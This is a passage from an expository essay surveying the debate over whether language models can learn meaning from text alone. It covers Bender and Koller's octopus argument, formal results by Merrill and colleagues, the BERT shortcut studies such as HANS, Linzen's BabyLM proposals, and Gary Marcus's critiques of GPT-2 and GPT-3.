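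That prediction failed almost at once. As Michael reports, Branwen gave several of the prompts to GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, produced reasonable advice about the bear. GPT-3 fits Bender and Koller's definition of a language model, a system trained only to predict strings of text, so its correct arithmetic counts directly against their prediction. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a short paper on teaching the debate to undergraduates, also cites later experiments in which small transformers learned to add.

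Guerzhoy argues that Bender and Koller paid too little attention to inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learner before it sees any data. An octopus that followed Occam's razor would consider many theories of the world above the sea and settle on the simplest one that explained the messages. Guerzhoy compares it to the early astronomers, who worked out how the planets move without being able to touch them. The octopus is in a little worse position, though, because astronomers could see the planets and choose where to look, as Guerzhoy notes.

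The bear example is harder to judge. Michael objected that Branwen had to engineer the prompt, and that GPT-3 had almost certainly been trained on official advice about bears and could have roughly reproduced it, whereas Bender and Koller had wanted a test of improvisation. But Bender and Koller never said what a good answer would be. The usual North American advice is to play dead if a grizzly attacks but fight back against a black bear. Today's chatbots give this sort of advice without an engineered prompt. They are less useful as evidence than GPT-3, because their developers also train them on human feedback and often on images, and Bender and Koller had allowed that such data could teach meaning.

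GPT-2's failures had not been very good evidence either, because a bad continuation can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that the prompt didn't call for it. A language model learns to continue web text the way it usually continues, and a story about a bear can continue in many silly ways. People also tend not to write down what is obvious. Michael asks whether one is more likely to read "pigs fly" or "pigs walk". A model that knew what pigs do might still predict "pigs fly". Michael warned that believers can use this ambiguity to excuse any failure, and that skeptics can dismiss any success with a similar excuse.

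Better answers do count against the claim about behavior, because that claim is about answers. Passed tests cannot strictly refute it, since a harder test might always exist. But Bender and Koller gave arithmetic as an example of something no pure language model could do, and they were wrong about that. Each time skeptics have to predict failure on a harder test instead, there is less reason to believe the prediction.

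Bender and Koller's claim of principle is about understanding rather than answers. By their definition, understanding A's plea means recovering what A wants. A sensible reply doesn't by itself show that a model has done this, because the model might have produced it by recall or by a shortcut. Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose a test of common sense called the Winograd Schema Challenge, was once asked what to conclude if a statistical system passed, and answered that the test would then not be what its designers had thought. Bender and Koller reasoned the same way about translation. Some systems had begun to learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated pairs. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever matched ordinary ones, the surprising lesson might be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

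A skeptic can defend the claim of principle in this way indefinitely. But Bender and Koller had said that the lack of meaning would show in what the system wrote. If it never shows, then either the system has learned meaning or meaning makes no difference to its writing. A skeptic who chooses the second option holds Searle's view that a system could write as if it understood without understanding anything, and can no longer use Bender and Koller's argument to predict what language models will fail to do.

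### How much a reader could work out from text alone

The claim of principle is weakest at its last step, that nobody can learn a relation from one side of it. Statisticians routinely infer things they have not observed. Suppose someone records every day whether a colleague brought an umbrella, but not the weather. From enough records, a program could infer that there are two kinds of day, that each kind tends to come in runs, and that umbrellas go with one of them. It could not infer that this kind is called rain or what rain is like, but a single observation of the weather would let it label all the other days. Michael makes this point with hidden Markov models, which work this way, but he also notes that the designer specifies in advance what sort of structure the program looks for.

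Michael then imagines the octopus learning about color. It learns from the messages alone where each color word lies on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool, without knowing what "light" or "warm" means. Then it follows the cable ashore, and A shows it an example of each extreme. It can now recognize lavender without ever having been shown anything lavender. In Michael's view, it learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land".

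Bender accepted a good part of this in the chat. She wrote that language has so much structure that a learner with a "toe hold" in the world could in principle use it to get "a long ways". Experiments can help show how big a toehold the learner needs. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, cite one in which a model trained only on text recovered much of the geometry of color space. In another, language models needed only a few grounded examples to line up their own structure with the real one. These results suggest that, at least for color, a learner can get most of the structure from text.

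The Java example has a related problem, because code on GitHub includes unit tests, short programs in which a programmer states what result a function should give. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from these tests, but said that the developer would first have to equip it to identify and interpret them, which would amount to partial grounding. Michael replied that next-word prediction already equips a model to do this. After "assertEquals(add(3, 5), ", the next token is most likely 8, and a model that can work out the sum will predict it better than one that can't.

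This creates a dilemma for Bender and Koller. If unit tests count as partial grounding, then so do worked sums, exam papers with answers, and arguments in which one person corrects another. The web is full of these, so their claim that text alone cannot in principle teach meaning would apply only to a kind of text that no large language model trains on. If unit tests are only form, then form can teach at least some meaning.

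Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked mathematically how far such assertions could take a learner. They wrote ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, meaning the text around it. Their imaginary learner has access to an oracle, which always answers correctly when asked whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

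ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise

The oracle gives the learner far more help than real text could. After asking it finitely many questions about an expression, the learner must assign the expression a representation. The learner succeeds if a second program, which cannot consult the oracle, can use the representations to tell whether any two expressions have the same value in any context where both make sense.

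Their first theorem shows that the learner can always succeed if the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value wherever it appears, as in plain arithmetic. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, queries the oracle about whether each one equals the target, and stops at the first that does. The search stops at "4" for both "2+2" and "4", so they get the same representation. The method is extremely slow but always finishes. It gives the learner complete information about which expressions are equal, but none about what the number four is.

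The second theorem shows that the learner can fail in languages where the value of an expression can depend on its context, like a variable in a program or a pronoun in English. Merrill and colleagues prove this with a family of tiny programs that share a secret number m, which may be infinite. Each program contains a function that returns True if some number n is less than m. The learner has to find out whether calling the function always gives the same result as writing True.

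Suppose the learner asks about n = 5, n = 100 and n = 1,000, and the oracle returns "same" each time. These answers fit both an infinite m, where the two are always the same, and m = 1,001, where the two differ from n = 1,001 onward. More "same" answers can't settle whether m is infinite, because some finite m will always fit them too. A learner that stops after finitely many questions must therefore get some cases wrong.

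The proof is sound, but it gives Bender and Koller less support than the paper's title suggests. It requires a learner to be perfect across infinitely many contexts, and Merrill and colleagues acknowledge that their definition doesn't allow for the kind of mistakes people make. If n has an upper limit, the difficulty mostly goes away, because the learner can find m by halving the range with each question. For n up to a million, that takes about 20 questions. The obstacle also isn't specific to text. A learner that could run the programs but saw only their output would still have finitely many results, which would fit more than one value of m. The theorem seems to be mostly about the difficulty any learner has in generalizing from limited evidence.

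Merrill and colleagues make no strong claim about natural language, though they expect it to be harder than code. One of their reasons is closer to Bender and Koller's original worry. The English word "that" can refer to different things depending on the situation in which someone says it, and the text may contain no trace of that situation.

Michael also raises a problem about cause and effect, which is that the octopus can only listen. If programmers tend to choose their test cases in a biased way, a learner that only reads code may be unable to tell their habits from the rules of Java, and its guesses will go wrong when the habits change. A learner that could run its own programs could check which is which. The reports of other people's experiments found in text should help, but nobody has shown how far they can replace running one's own.

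### Whether words get their meaning from the world

Piantadosi and Hill objected to the argument's first step, its definition of meaning. They held that a word gets its meaning mainly from its conceptual role, which is how its concept relates to other concepts. Their best example is the postage stamp. People would still recognize a stamp if it were made of glass, larger than a house, or only an entry in an online account, because they know how stamps relate to paying, letters and delivery. Text is full of such relations, so on this view a model that has learned that people put stamps on letters to get them delivered has learned part of what "stamp" means.

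The octopus doesn't know what a coconut looks like, so it lacks part of the concept. Piantadosi and Hill compare it to people who used the word "water" before anyone knew that water is H₂O. Those people also lacked part of the concept, but nobody would say that the word meant nothing to them. On this view, reference to objects is an optional element of meaning that matters more for some words than for others. It also follows that one has to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings, because its training data and architecture don't show this.

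Some of Piantadosi and Hill's criticism does not apply to Bender and Koller's argument. Piantadosi and Hill list words that refer to nothing, such as "justice" and "perpetual motion machine", to show that meaning does not depend on reference. But Bender and Koller had defined meaning by communicative intent, and had explicitly allowed for intents about abstract and hypothetical things. Piantadosi and Hill's argument about intent was weaker. They considered it "probable" that large models plan implicitly when they write, which in 2022 was more of a conjecture than a finding.

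Conceptual role may not completely remove the need for grounding. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) considers a related theory called inferentialism, in which a sentence's meaning lies in what one may infer from it, and observes that even this theory requires some interaction with the world. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different response, which it credits to Mandelkern and Linzen. People can refer to the Andromeda galaxy, or to the mathematician Peano, without having perceived either, because they belong to a community that has long used those names. A model that learns from the community's writing might inherit reference in the same way. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether a model belongs to the community in the relevant sense.

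If meaning is conceptual role, text can clearly teach much of it. If it is a relation to intents, the answer depends on how well a learner can infer people's intents from their writing, and Bender and Koller did not prove that this is impossible. Christopher Potts and colleagues reached a similar view in the section on understanding in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). They thought it far from obvious that foundation models alone could ever understand language, but they knew of no definitive reason why not, and judged that skepticism about future models "may be premature". NLP researchers split about evenly on a version of the question in a 2022 survey.

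Yonatan Bisk and colleagues took a milder position in "Experience Grounds Language" (2020). They described a series of widening "world scopes" from which a system might learn. In their view, a model that has only read text is missing something, and adding perception and action should help. Bender and Koller summarized the view as holding that a learner with more kinds of information besides text can learn more facets of meaning, and called this an exciting direction. The view fits the evidence about color rather well. It also gives researchers something to do next, whereas the claim that text alone cannot teach meaning in principle is, on its own, mostly about what not to expect.

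### Bender's position in 2025 and 2026

Bender has not softened her position. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an encyclopedia-style article, Bender (January 2026) described "wide-spread, unsupported claims" that researchers had achieved general approaches to natural language understanding. One of her examples was the use of the SuperGLUE benchmark as a proxy for generality. In 2020 she and Koller had called SuperGLUE a good step because it tested models on several tasks at once. In a May 2026 post, *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*, she called language models synthetic text extruding machines, which model "which bits of words tend to co-occur", and rejected "AI" as a name for any technology. *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos*, the September 2026 episode of her podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, treats talk of "superhuman AI" as hype.

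Much of Bender's case is now about vocabulary. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, quotes her suggestion that people replace "AI" with the deliberately silly acronym SALAMI and then ask, "does the SALAMI understand?" The joke shows how much the word "intelligence" suggests without any argument, but it gives no reason to think that language models don't understand, because a similar name for the brain would make the same question sound just as silly. Kagan-Kans thinks Bender is probably the person most responsible for the view that language models are only autocomplete, and that the view was perhaps defensible in 2023 but is much less so now.

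In a newer objection to the octopus argument, some writers compare language models to Deafblind people, who learn concepts without sight or hearing, and argue that a model's lack of senses should not matter either. Bender (2026), in slides for a talk, replied that nobody has shown that language models have inner lives and relationships as people do, and that the comparison dehumanizes Deafblind people. The 2020 paper contains a more direct reply. Bender and Koller argued that learning meaning requires contact with the world and with other people who are attending to the same thing. They did not require any particular sense, and a Deafblind child has both kinds of contact through touch.

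Some of Bender's recent statements go further than the paper did. In a lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance", and compared it to a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is false, since a system that answered by chance would not get sums right so reliably. She may have meant that training rewards likely text and that truth is a by-product. Michael made a similar point in 2020, that nothing leads a language model to separate true facts from claims that people often repeat. That is a fair criticism of a pure language model, but a weaker one of systems that developers have trained further to give correct answers.

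## Linguists' evidence that models used shortcuts

In 2019, several research groups published experiments suggesting that BERT often answered test questions correctly by using shortcuts, which are patterns in a test set that give right answers without the skill the test was meant to measure. The researchers looked for these shortcuts, then changed the tests so that they no longer worked. Bender and Koller cited the experiments in support of their position, but the experiments are about capability, so results from better models could overturn their conclusions.

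### Picking the sentence with "not" in it

*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) examined a score by BERT-large that seemed too high. Each test item gives a claim, a reason for it and two possible assumptions, and the model must choose the assumption that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. Choosing correctly seems to require some knowledge of search engines and monopolies. In an earlier competition, all but one of the systems had scored 60 percent or less. BERT-large reached 77 percent in its best run, three points below untrained people, after fine-tuning on only 1,210 examples.

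Niven and Kao found that the right assumption contained the word "not" more often than the wrong one. The word appeared in just one of the two assumptions in 64 percent of the items, and choosing that assumption gave the right answer in 61 percent of those items. Someone who followed this rule and guessed on the rest would score about 57 percent without reading the argument. The rule barely helped on the test portion, so BERT must have combined many such cues. When Niven and Kao hid the argument's claim and reason and gave BERT only the two assumptions, it still scored up to 71 percent.

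They then made the cues useless by adding a copy of every item with the claim negated and the right answer switched. For "Google is a harmful monopoly," the right answer was now the assumption that all other search engines redirect to Google. A system that uses only the assumptions will give the same answer to both versions, so it gets one right and one wrong. BERT, still trained on the original items, scored 50 percent on average and 53 percent at best.

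Niven and Kao concluded that BERT "has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That fairly describes what BERT learned from 1,210 examples in which the cues worked, but it doesn't show what a model could learn from better examples. They also called BERT a very strong learner because it had found subtler cues than the simpler models.

### Matching words instead of reading sentences

Models had far more training data for entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On GLUE's largest entailment task, the smaller version of BERT scored 84 percent. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that it relied on a simple rule of answering yes whenever every word of the second sentence also appeared in the first.

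"The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", because it was the actor who paid. The rule checks whether each word of the second sentence occurs in the first. All of them do, so the rule gives the wrong answer, yes. It also gives yes when the second sentence is "The actor paid the doctor", which uses the same words, and this time the answer is correct. A test with only pairs of this second kind can't distinguish a model that interprets the passive correctly from one that matches words.

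McCoy and colleagues also tested two narrower rules. One accepts any unbroken run of words from the first sentence, and the other accepts any complete clause or phrase in it. They wrote 30 templates, half for pairs on which a rule gives the right answer and half for pairs on which it gives the wrong one, so guessing would score 50 percent. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template and named the collection HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). NLI stands for natural language inference, another name for entailment.

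| Rule | A misleading pair | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the words appear in the first sentence | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| The words form an unbroken run | "The doctor near the actor danced", so "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| The words form a complete clause or phrase | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

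BERT misjudged every misleading passive like the one about the doctor. Three trained linguists scored 97 percent on a sample of HANS. Online workers scored only 76 percent, so some of the sentences are hard, but they did equally well on both kinds of pair. BERT's errors were almost all on one kind, which is strong evidence that it used something like these rules.

BERT's training data favored the word-matching rule. Of the training pairs to which the rule applied, 2,158 supported it and 261 contradicted it, and about half of those 261 involved a negation that a model could handle with a second shortcut. BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge it needed, since other experiments had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects. McCoy and colleagues thought the entailment data contained too little evidence that this knowledge was relevant.

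"Right for the Wrong Reasons" reports an experiment that added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to BERT's training data. BERT then scored almost 100 percent on HANS, and its score on the ordinary test did not fall. But some of the gain came from a new shortcut. When the added pairs included passives for which the right answer was no but none for which it was yes, BERT got every one of the missing kind wrong, apparently because it had learned to answer no to passives. On a separate set of sentences comparing two things, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy on misleading short pairs from 28 to 73 percent, but on long ones only from 26 to 33 percent.

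### What a robin is not

Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, had BERT supply the last word of sentences from psychologists' experiments on people. Ettinger didn't fine-tune BERT first, so a poor training set for the task couldn't explain its failures. To test negation, Ettinger used 72 short sentences such as "A robin is a" and "A robin is not a", and compared the probabilities BERT gave to two endings, here "bird" and "tree", one of which made the sentence true. BERT gave the true ending the higher probability in every sentence without "not" and in none of the sentences with it. For "A robin is not a", BERT-large's top two guesses were "robin" and "bird".

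What BERT had got wrong is less clear. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, and Google had trained BERT to predict what people write. On some more natural sentences, such as ones about whether smokers find quitting difficult, BERT-large gave the true ending the higher probability in every negated case. Ettinger thought it had probably just seen more statements of that kind. In the 1983 study that supplied the robin sentences, people's brain responses about 0.4 seconds after a word showed that they, like BERT, expected "bird" more than "tree" even after "not". People given time to think recognize that "A robin is not a bird" is false, but BERT's only output was its prediction.

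Ettinger also compared two sizes of BERT, with 110 million and 340 million parameters. On a test of common sense, the larger model's first guess was right 35 percent of the time, against 24 percent for the smaller. One item asked what Pablo might borrow from a neighbor to cut lumber, and the larger model guessed "car". On sentences that reverse who did what to whom, the larger model favored the better ending 86 percent of the time, against 75 percent for the smaller. Both models scored zero on the simple negated sentences, which was a reason to doubt that size alone would fix everything.

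### Linzen's call for human-sized training data

Tal Linzen, one of the designers of HANS, extended the criticism to leaderboards such as SuperGLUE in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (2020), presented at the same conference where Bender and Koller presented their octopus thought experiment. He argued that these leaderboards rewarded the wrong thing. Their test items come from the same source as their training items, so a shortcut that works in training also works in the test. They also ignore how much text a model was trained on. By his estimate, Google trained BERT on 3.3 billion words and T5, a year later, on 130 billion.

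Children learn language from far fewer words than language models do. In recordings an MIT professor made at home, his child heard or spoke about eight million words between the ages of 9 and 24 months. Linzen put the total before adulthood at under 100 million. Many children hear much less. Among the Tsimane people of Bolivia, adults spend about one-fifteenth as much time per hour talking to children as highly educated American families do. People also consistently apply what they have learned to rare or new kinds of sentences, while the behavior of systems at the time on unfamiliar cases was "unpredictable and inconsistent with that of humans".

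Linzen proposed leaderboards on which every model would learn from the same text, in several languages and sometimes limited to fewer than 100 million words. Experts would write the tests so that known shortcuts would fail, and nobody would fine-tune a model on examples from the test itself. He anticipated the objection that comparing word counts is unfair because children also see and touch things. He wrote that it was unclear whether any plausible amount of such experience could make up for the difference between 50 million words and 130 billion, and he wanted researchers to measure how much such experience helped.

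He did not deny that large models were useful, but he worried that the designs that perform best with unlimited text might be the wrong ones for learning as people do. Nobody would find this out, he feared, while designs that need less text kept performing worse. GPT-3 appeared the same month as his paper. It partly met one of his wishes, which was for models that can take on a new task with little instruction, but OpenAI had trained it on roughly 2,000 times as many words as a person hears while growing up.

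### Bowman's reply and later scores

Some admirers of the shortcut studies came to regret that the studies had contributed to researchers underestimating models. Bowman (2021), in *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, argued that academic NLP had become so wary of hype that it often understated what models could do. One example was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which researchers kept citing as if it described current models. Jia and Liang had fooled question-answering systems by adding distracting sentences to the passages. The best system they studied scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the altered test, while BERT later scored 64 and XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 69.

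Bowman criticized Linzen's paper, among others, for its remark about unpredictable behavior. The criticism is only half fair. Linzen cited Jia and Liang, who tested systems older than BERT, but the same sentence also cited HANS, which tested BERT itself.

Bowman's broader point, that researchers often studied outdated models, is harder to answer. In a random sample of ten papers from a 2021 conference that analyzed pretrained models, none studied a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT. Results from older models can be badly misleading about newer ones. On SuperGLUE's version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a newer model with a similar design, scored 96 percent. Bowman also warned that a model's score shows little about its ability if the test includes only items that a particular model gets wrong. That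 objection does not apply to HANS, because McCoy and colleagues built it to test for specific rules that BERT might have turned out not to use.

Bowman thought that understating models' abilities was dangerous as well as inaccurate. A company that can see its system working has little reason to trust researchers who say the system doesn't understand language, and it may then ignore them when they warn, correctly, that the system is biased. Researchers who misjudge what current models can do would also be unprepared for the effects of later models.

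BERT still fails HANS, but newer models do much better. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of how to remove shortcuts, reports that BERT with ordinary training scores about 10, 1 and 5 percent on the three groups of misleading pairs. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports that on the word-matching part of HANS, the 11-billion-parameter T5 scores 99 percent and a version of DeBERTa scores 98 percent. Half the pairs in that part are misleading, so a model that only matched words would score about 50 percent.

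Some of the improvement came from scale, though perhaps not from the number of parameters. DeBERTa-v3-Base, the DeBERTa model in question, is not much larger than the BERT that failed, but its developers had improved the training method and used more text. *In-context Learning Generalizes, But Not Always Robustly* (2023) cites an experiment in which GPT-3 and RoBERTa, an improved BERT hundreds of times smaller than GPT-3, did about equally well on HANS after fine-tuning on the same entailment data. This suggests that a bigger model will also use a shortcut if fine-tuning rewards doing so.

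The evidence that size helps is stronger when researchers don't fine-tune the models. In *Lost in Inference*, Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024) gave HANS and four other entailment tests to models from the Llama and Mistral families. Most scores were poor when the prompt contained no examples, improved a lot with even one, and leveled off at around ten. Larger models did better on HANS, including among three Llama models trained on the same amount of text. The researchers also trained two models from scratch on two trillion tokens, and the one with 8 billion parameters never rose above chance on HANS. They found almost no overlap between HANS and the training text, so the models had not memorized the answers. They also examined 40 of the largest Llama's mistakes on the ordinary entailment test and found that the right answer was open to some interpretation in every case.

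Branwen had predicted roughly this, that larger models trained on more varied text would stop relying on surface patterns. The word-matching result proved wrong as a claim about what neural networks can't do, but it was correct as a criticism of how researchers had been reading benchmark scores in 2019.

### Unusual inputs

Passing HANS shows that a model no longer uses three particular rules, but it might be using others, and there is no complete list of those. When McCoy and colleagues retrained BERT without the relevant examples, it passed HANS but still followed a false rule about passives. The need for examples in the prompt is another sign of fragility, because a person who understands both sentences about the doctor doesn't need to see other pairs first.

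More training text also makes it harder to tell whether a model can handle unfamiliar sentences, because a sentence that was unusual for BERT may be ordinary for a model trained on 100 times as much text. High scores on tests from 2019 can't show whether a model has become better at kinds of sentence it has never seen or has just seen more kinds. The difference hardly matters to users, because the system works on more of what they type either way, but it matters a great deal for Linzen's question.

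### Grammar from a child's share of words

Linzen's complaint about the amount of text is related to an older argument in linguistics. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the right one. He concluded that they must be born with constraints specific to language, which he called Universal Grammar. The usual example is turning a statement into a yes-or-no question. With "The boy is happy," moving the first "is" to the front gives the same result as moving the main clause's "is." The two rules give different results only for a sentence like "The boy who is smiling is happy," where moving the first "is" produces "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Chomsky thought children hear too few such sentences to learn the right rule from them. Linzen took the milder position that people's powerful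 inductive biases probably came from both innate building blocks and experience, while Gary Marcus argued for innate structure throughout the mind.

Steven Piantadosi argued in 2023 that large language models had refuted Chomsky's argument. The models write grammatical sentences without a built-in grammar, which is good evidence that a general-purpose learner can get grammar from text. But Chomsky's argument was about how little language a child hears, and the models Piantadosi meant were trained on thousands of times more. Answering it would require training a model on about as many words as a child hears.

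The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that Linzen helps run, has set this task since 2023. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder category. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), the report on the first round, says that large models typically need about 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as children do. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and a model passes an item if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

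Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, compared the best entries from the first three rounds of the competition with related studies. The highest BLiMP score was 81 percent with 10 million words of training text and 86 percent with 100 million. Individual people score around 90 percent, and children seem to reach adult-like grammar by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. The models did much worse on the constructions central to Chomsky's argument. A model with GPT-2's architecture, trained on 10 million words, scored 65 percent on a test of these constructions and was hardly better than chance at forming questions. Increasing the training text to as much as 100 million words did not help with questions. Bazin and colleagues conclude that these results don't support Piantadosi's claim but don't prove Chomsky right either. That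 seems correct, since a few years of competition entries can't show that no general learner would succeed.

BabyLM has also produced results that should trouble believers in innate grammar. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that some small models roughly match a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. For ordinary grammar, then, the trillions of additional words Llama was trained on made little difference. The small models still fell well short of both Llama and people on GLUE and SuperGLUE, where knowledge of the world matters more.

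Design matters more when text is scarce, as Max Welling had said in his reply to Sutton. In each of the first three rounds, much of the progress came from new architectures and training methods. The model that scored 86 percent learned both to fill in missing words, as BERT does, and to predict the next word. A plain GPT-2 design trained on a different set of 100 million words scored 75 percent. This gap is larger than the gain from ten times as much text.

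Making the training more like a childhood has so far helped little. Ordering the text from simple to complex gave no consistent improvement. Models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia text. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported that no entry trained on both text and pictures beat the organizers' baseline models. Grounding may still help children, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a parent pointing at a dog, and the organizers have said that their setup may have held these models back. But Linzen had asked researchers to test whether pictures can replace the missing billions of words, and nobody has yet shown that they can.

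The comparison with children also favors the models in some ways. They are allowed to train on the same text up to ten times, and the winner of the 2024 round drew two-thirds of its training data from educational web pages and machine-written text. For the 2026 round, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues added a category covering English, Dutch and Chinese, again much as Linzen had proposed (*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, 2026). *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the entry that led this category when they submitted it. That entry was trained on text that a large language model had summarized and translated, so it benefited indirectly from far more text than the rules allow.

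The organizers have also tried to test the small models with prompts instead of fine-tuning, as GPT-3's users do. Charpentier and colleagues report that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from examples in a prompt. They cite evidence that the mechanism behind this ability forms only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, roughly 20 to 40 times the number of words a person hears before adulthood.

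## Gary Marcus's case for built-in knowledge and symbols

Gary Marcus believed that the right kind of machine could learn a great deal from text. Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, blamed the failures of language models on the learner, whereas Bender and Koller blamed the training data. In a footnote to his January 2020 essay on GPT-2 in The Gradient, he called it absurd to excuse the model because it had never seen a picture, since anyone can follow a six-word story about a pair of unworn baby shoes without a picture.

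### GPT-2 as a test of Locke

Marcus used GPT-2 to test an old disagreement. Nativists, among whom he counted Plato, Kant, Chomsky and himself, hold that intelligence grows from innate foundations, such as a grammar or basic concepts of objects, space and time. Empiricists, often associated with John Locke, think that experience supplies nearly everything. GPT-2 came about as close to Locke's blank slate as anyone could build. OpenAI gave it a network and 40 gigabytes of text, but no grammar, parts of speech or concept of an object. It had eight million times as much data as Jeffrey Elman had in the 1990s, when he tried to get neural networks to learn language.

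In the essay, Marcus credits GPT-2 with writing fluently, staying roughly on topic and coping with typing errors. When he typed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent", it continued with "Greek". But when he tried five less obvious places, only one answer fitted. GPT-2 gave "Creole" for Mykonos and "English" for Hamburg.

Marcus's best-known prompts required only counting. Asked for the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, GPT-2 answered five. For four plates with one cookie on each, it answered 24. LeCun had dismissed such errors as a quirk of numbers, so Marcus showed that GPT-2 also made mistakes about objects, places and causes. It scored about 20.6 percent on a pilot benchmark of such questions, which Marcus had presented at a machine learning conference in December 2019.

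Marcus called GPT-2 a "monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis" and concluded that the hypothesis had so far failed. That was too much to conclude from one model at one size. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who later took up the argument, guessed that the human brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, roughly 100,000 times as many as GPT-2. He called the guess irresponsible, but even if it is far off, a small model's failure is weak evidence that a much larger one would fail. Locke was also writing about sensory experience, and GPT-2 had none. The baby shoes example doesn't fully answer this objection, because people who understand that story have already spent years seeing and handling things.

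### Prediction and interpretation

Marcus's better argument did not depend on GPT-2's size. He held that understanding a sentence takes interpretation as well as prediction. Shakespeare's audience probably didn't expect him to compare someone to a summer's day, but they understood him when he did. Conversely, a system can predict that a number will follow "the total number is" without working out how many trophies are on a table.

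A listener keeps a record of who did what, where and when, and updates it with each sentence. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, illustrated this by giving GPT-2 a prompt in which a speaker has left clothes at the dry cleaner's, has not yet picked them up, and asks where they are. GPT-2 produced "at my mom's house". It correctly predicted that a place would come next, but it did not keep track of where the clothes were.

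Branwen's argument about addition suggests that a model under enough pressure to predict well might learn to count the trophies. Marcus's examples show that a system can predict fairly well without keeping track of events, but they don't show that it will never learn to.

### Four steps toward robust AI

"The Next Decade in AI," published in February 2020, set out what Marcus would build instead. He wanted "robust" AI that could reliably apply its knowledge across many situations, as an ordinary adult does. He contrasted this with "pointillistic" intelligence, which works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that look similar.

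He proposed four steps:

1. a hybrid architecture that joins neural networks to the symbol manipulation of older AI
2. a large store of knowledge, some of it abstract and causal
3. the ability to reason with that knowledge
4. cognitive models, which are internal records of things, their properties and their relations that the system updates as events unfold

Video games already have something like the fourth. A game tracks where each character is and what it is carrying, and uses that to work out what happens next. Around 1970, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU did the same for a set of toy blocks and reasoned about where they were.

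To explain why he wanted symbols, Marcus described a small experiment he had first done in the 1990s. A simple neural network, the multilayer perceptron, learns to copy the four-digit binary numbers 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100. A person quickly guesses that the output always equals the input. But given 1111, the network typically outputs 1110. Every number in training ended in 0, so the network learned that the last digit is 0, and nothing it learned about the other digits carried over to the last one. A program containing the rule f(x) = x copies 1111 correctly, because x is a symbol that can stand for any number.

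This is a weakness of that kind of network, but the result doesn't apply directly to language models. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so what it learns about copying at one position can help at others.

Marcus also answered Sutton's "bitter lesson", arguing that the successes Sutton cited came from closed-ended problems such as Go and speech recognition, while common sense is open-ended. He doubted that a system trained the way Go programs are could have improvised a new air filter for the Apollo 13 astronauts. His central claim was that systems without detailed internal models of the world "will forever resemble GPT-2". This is a strong claim because it makes such models necessary for robust AI, but it leaves open whether a big enough network might form them by itself. If it could, Marcus would be wrong that engineers have to design for them, even though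 he would be right that intelligence needs them.

### The 157 tests of GPT-3

GPT-3 came out three months later, and Marcus tested it with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who studies commonsense reasoning. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. They published six failures in *GPT-3, Bloviator*, an August 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continues, "You are now dead." In another, someone has to get a wide dining table through a doorway, and GPT-3's solution is to cut the door in half with a table saw. In a third, GPT-3 has a lawyer with stained trousers go to court in a bathing suit.

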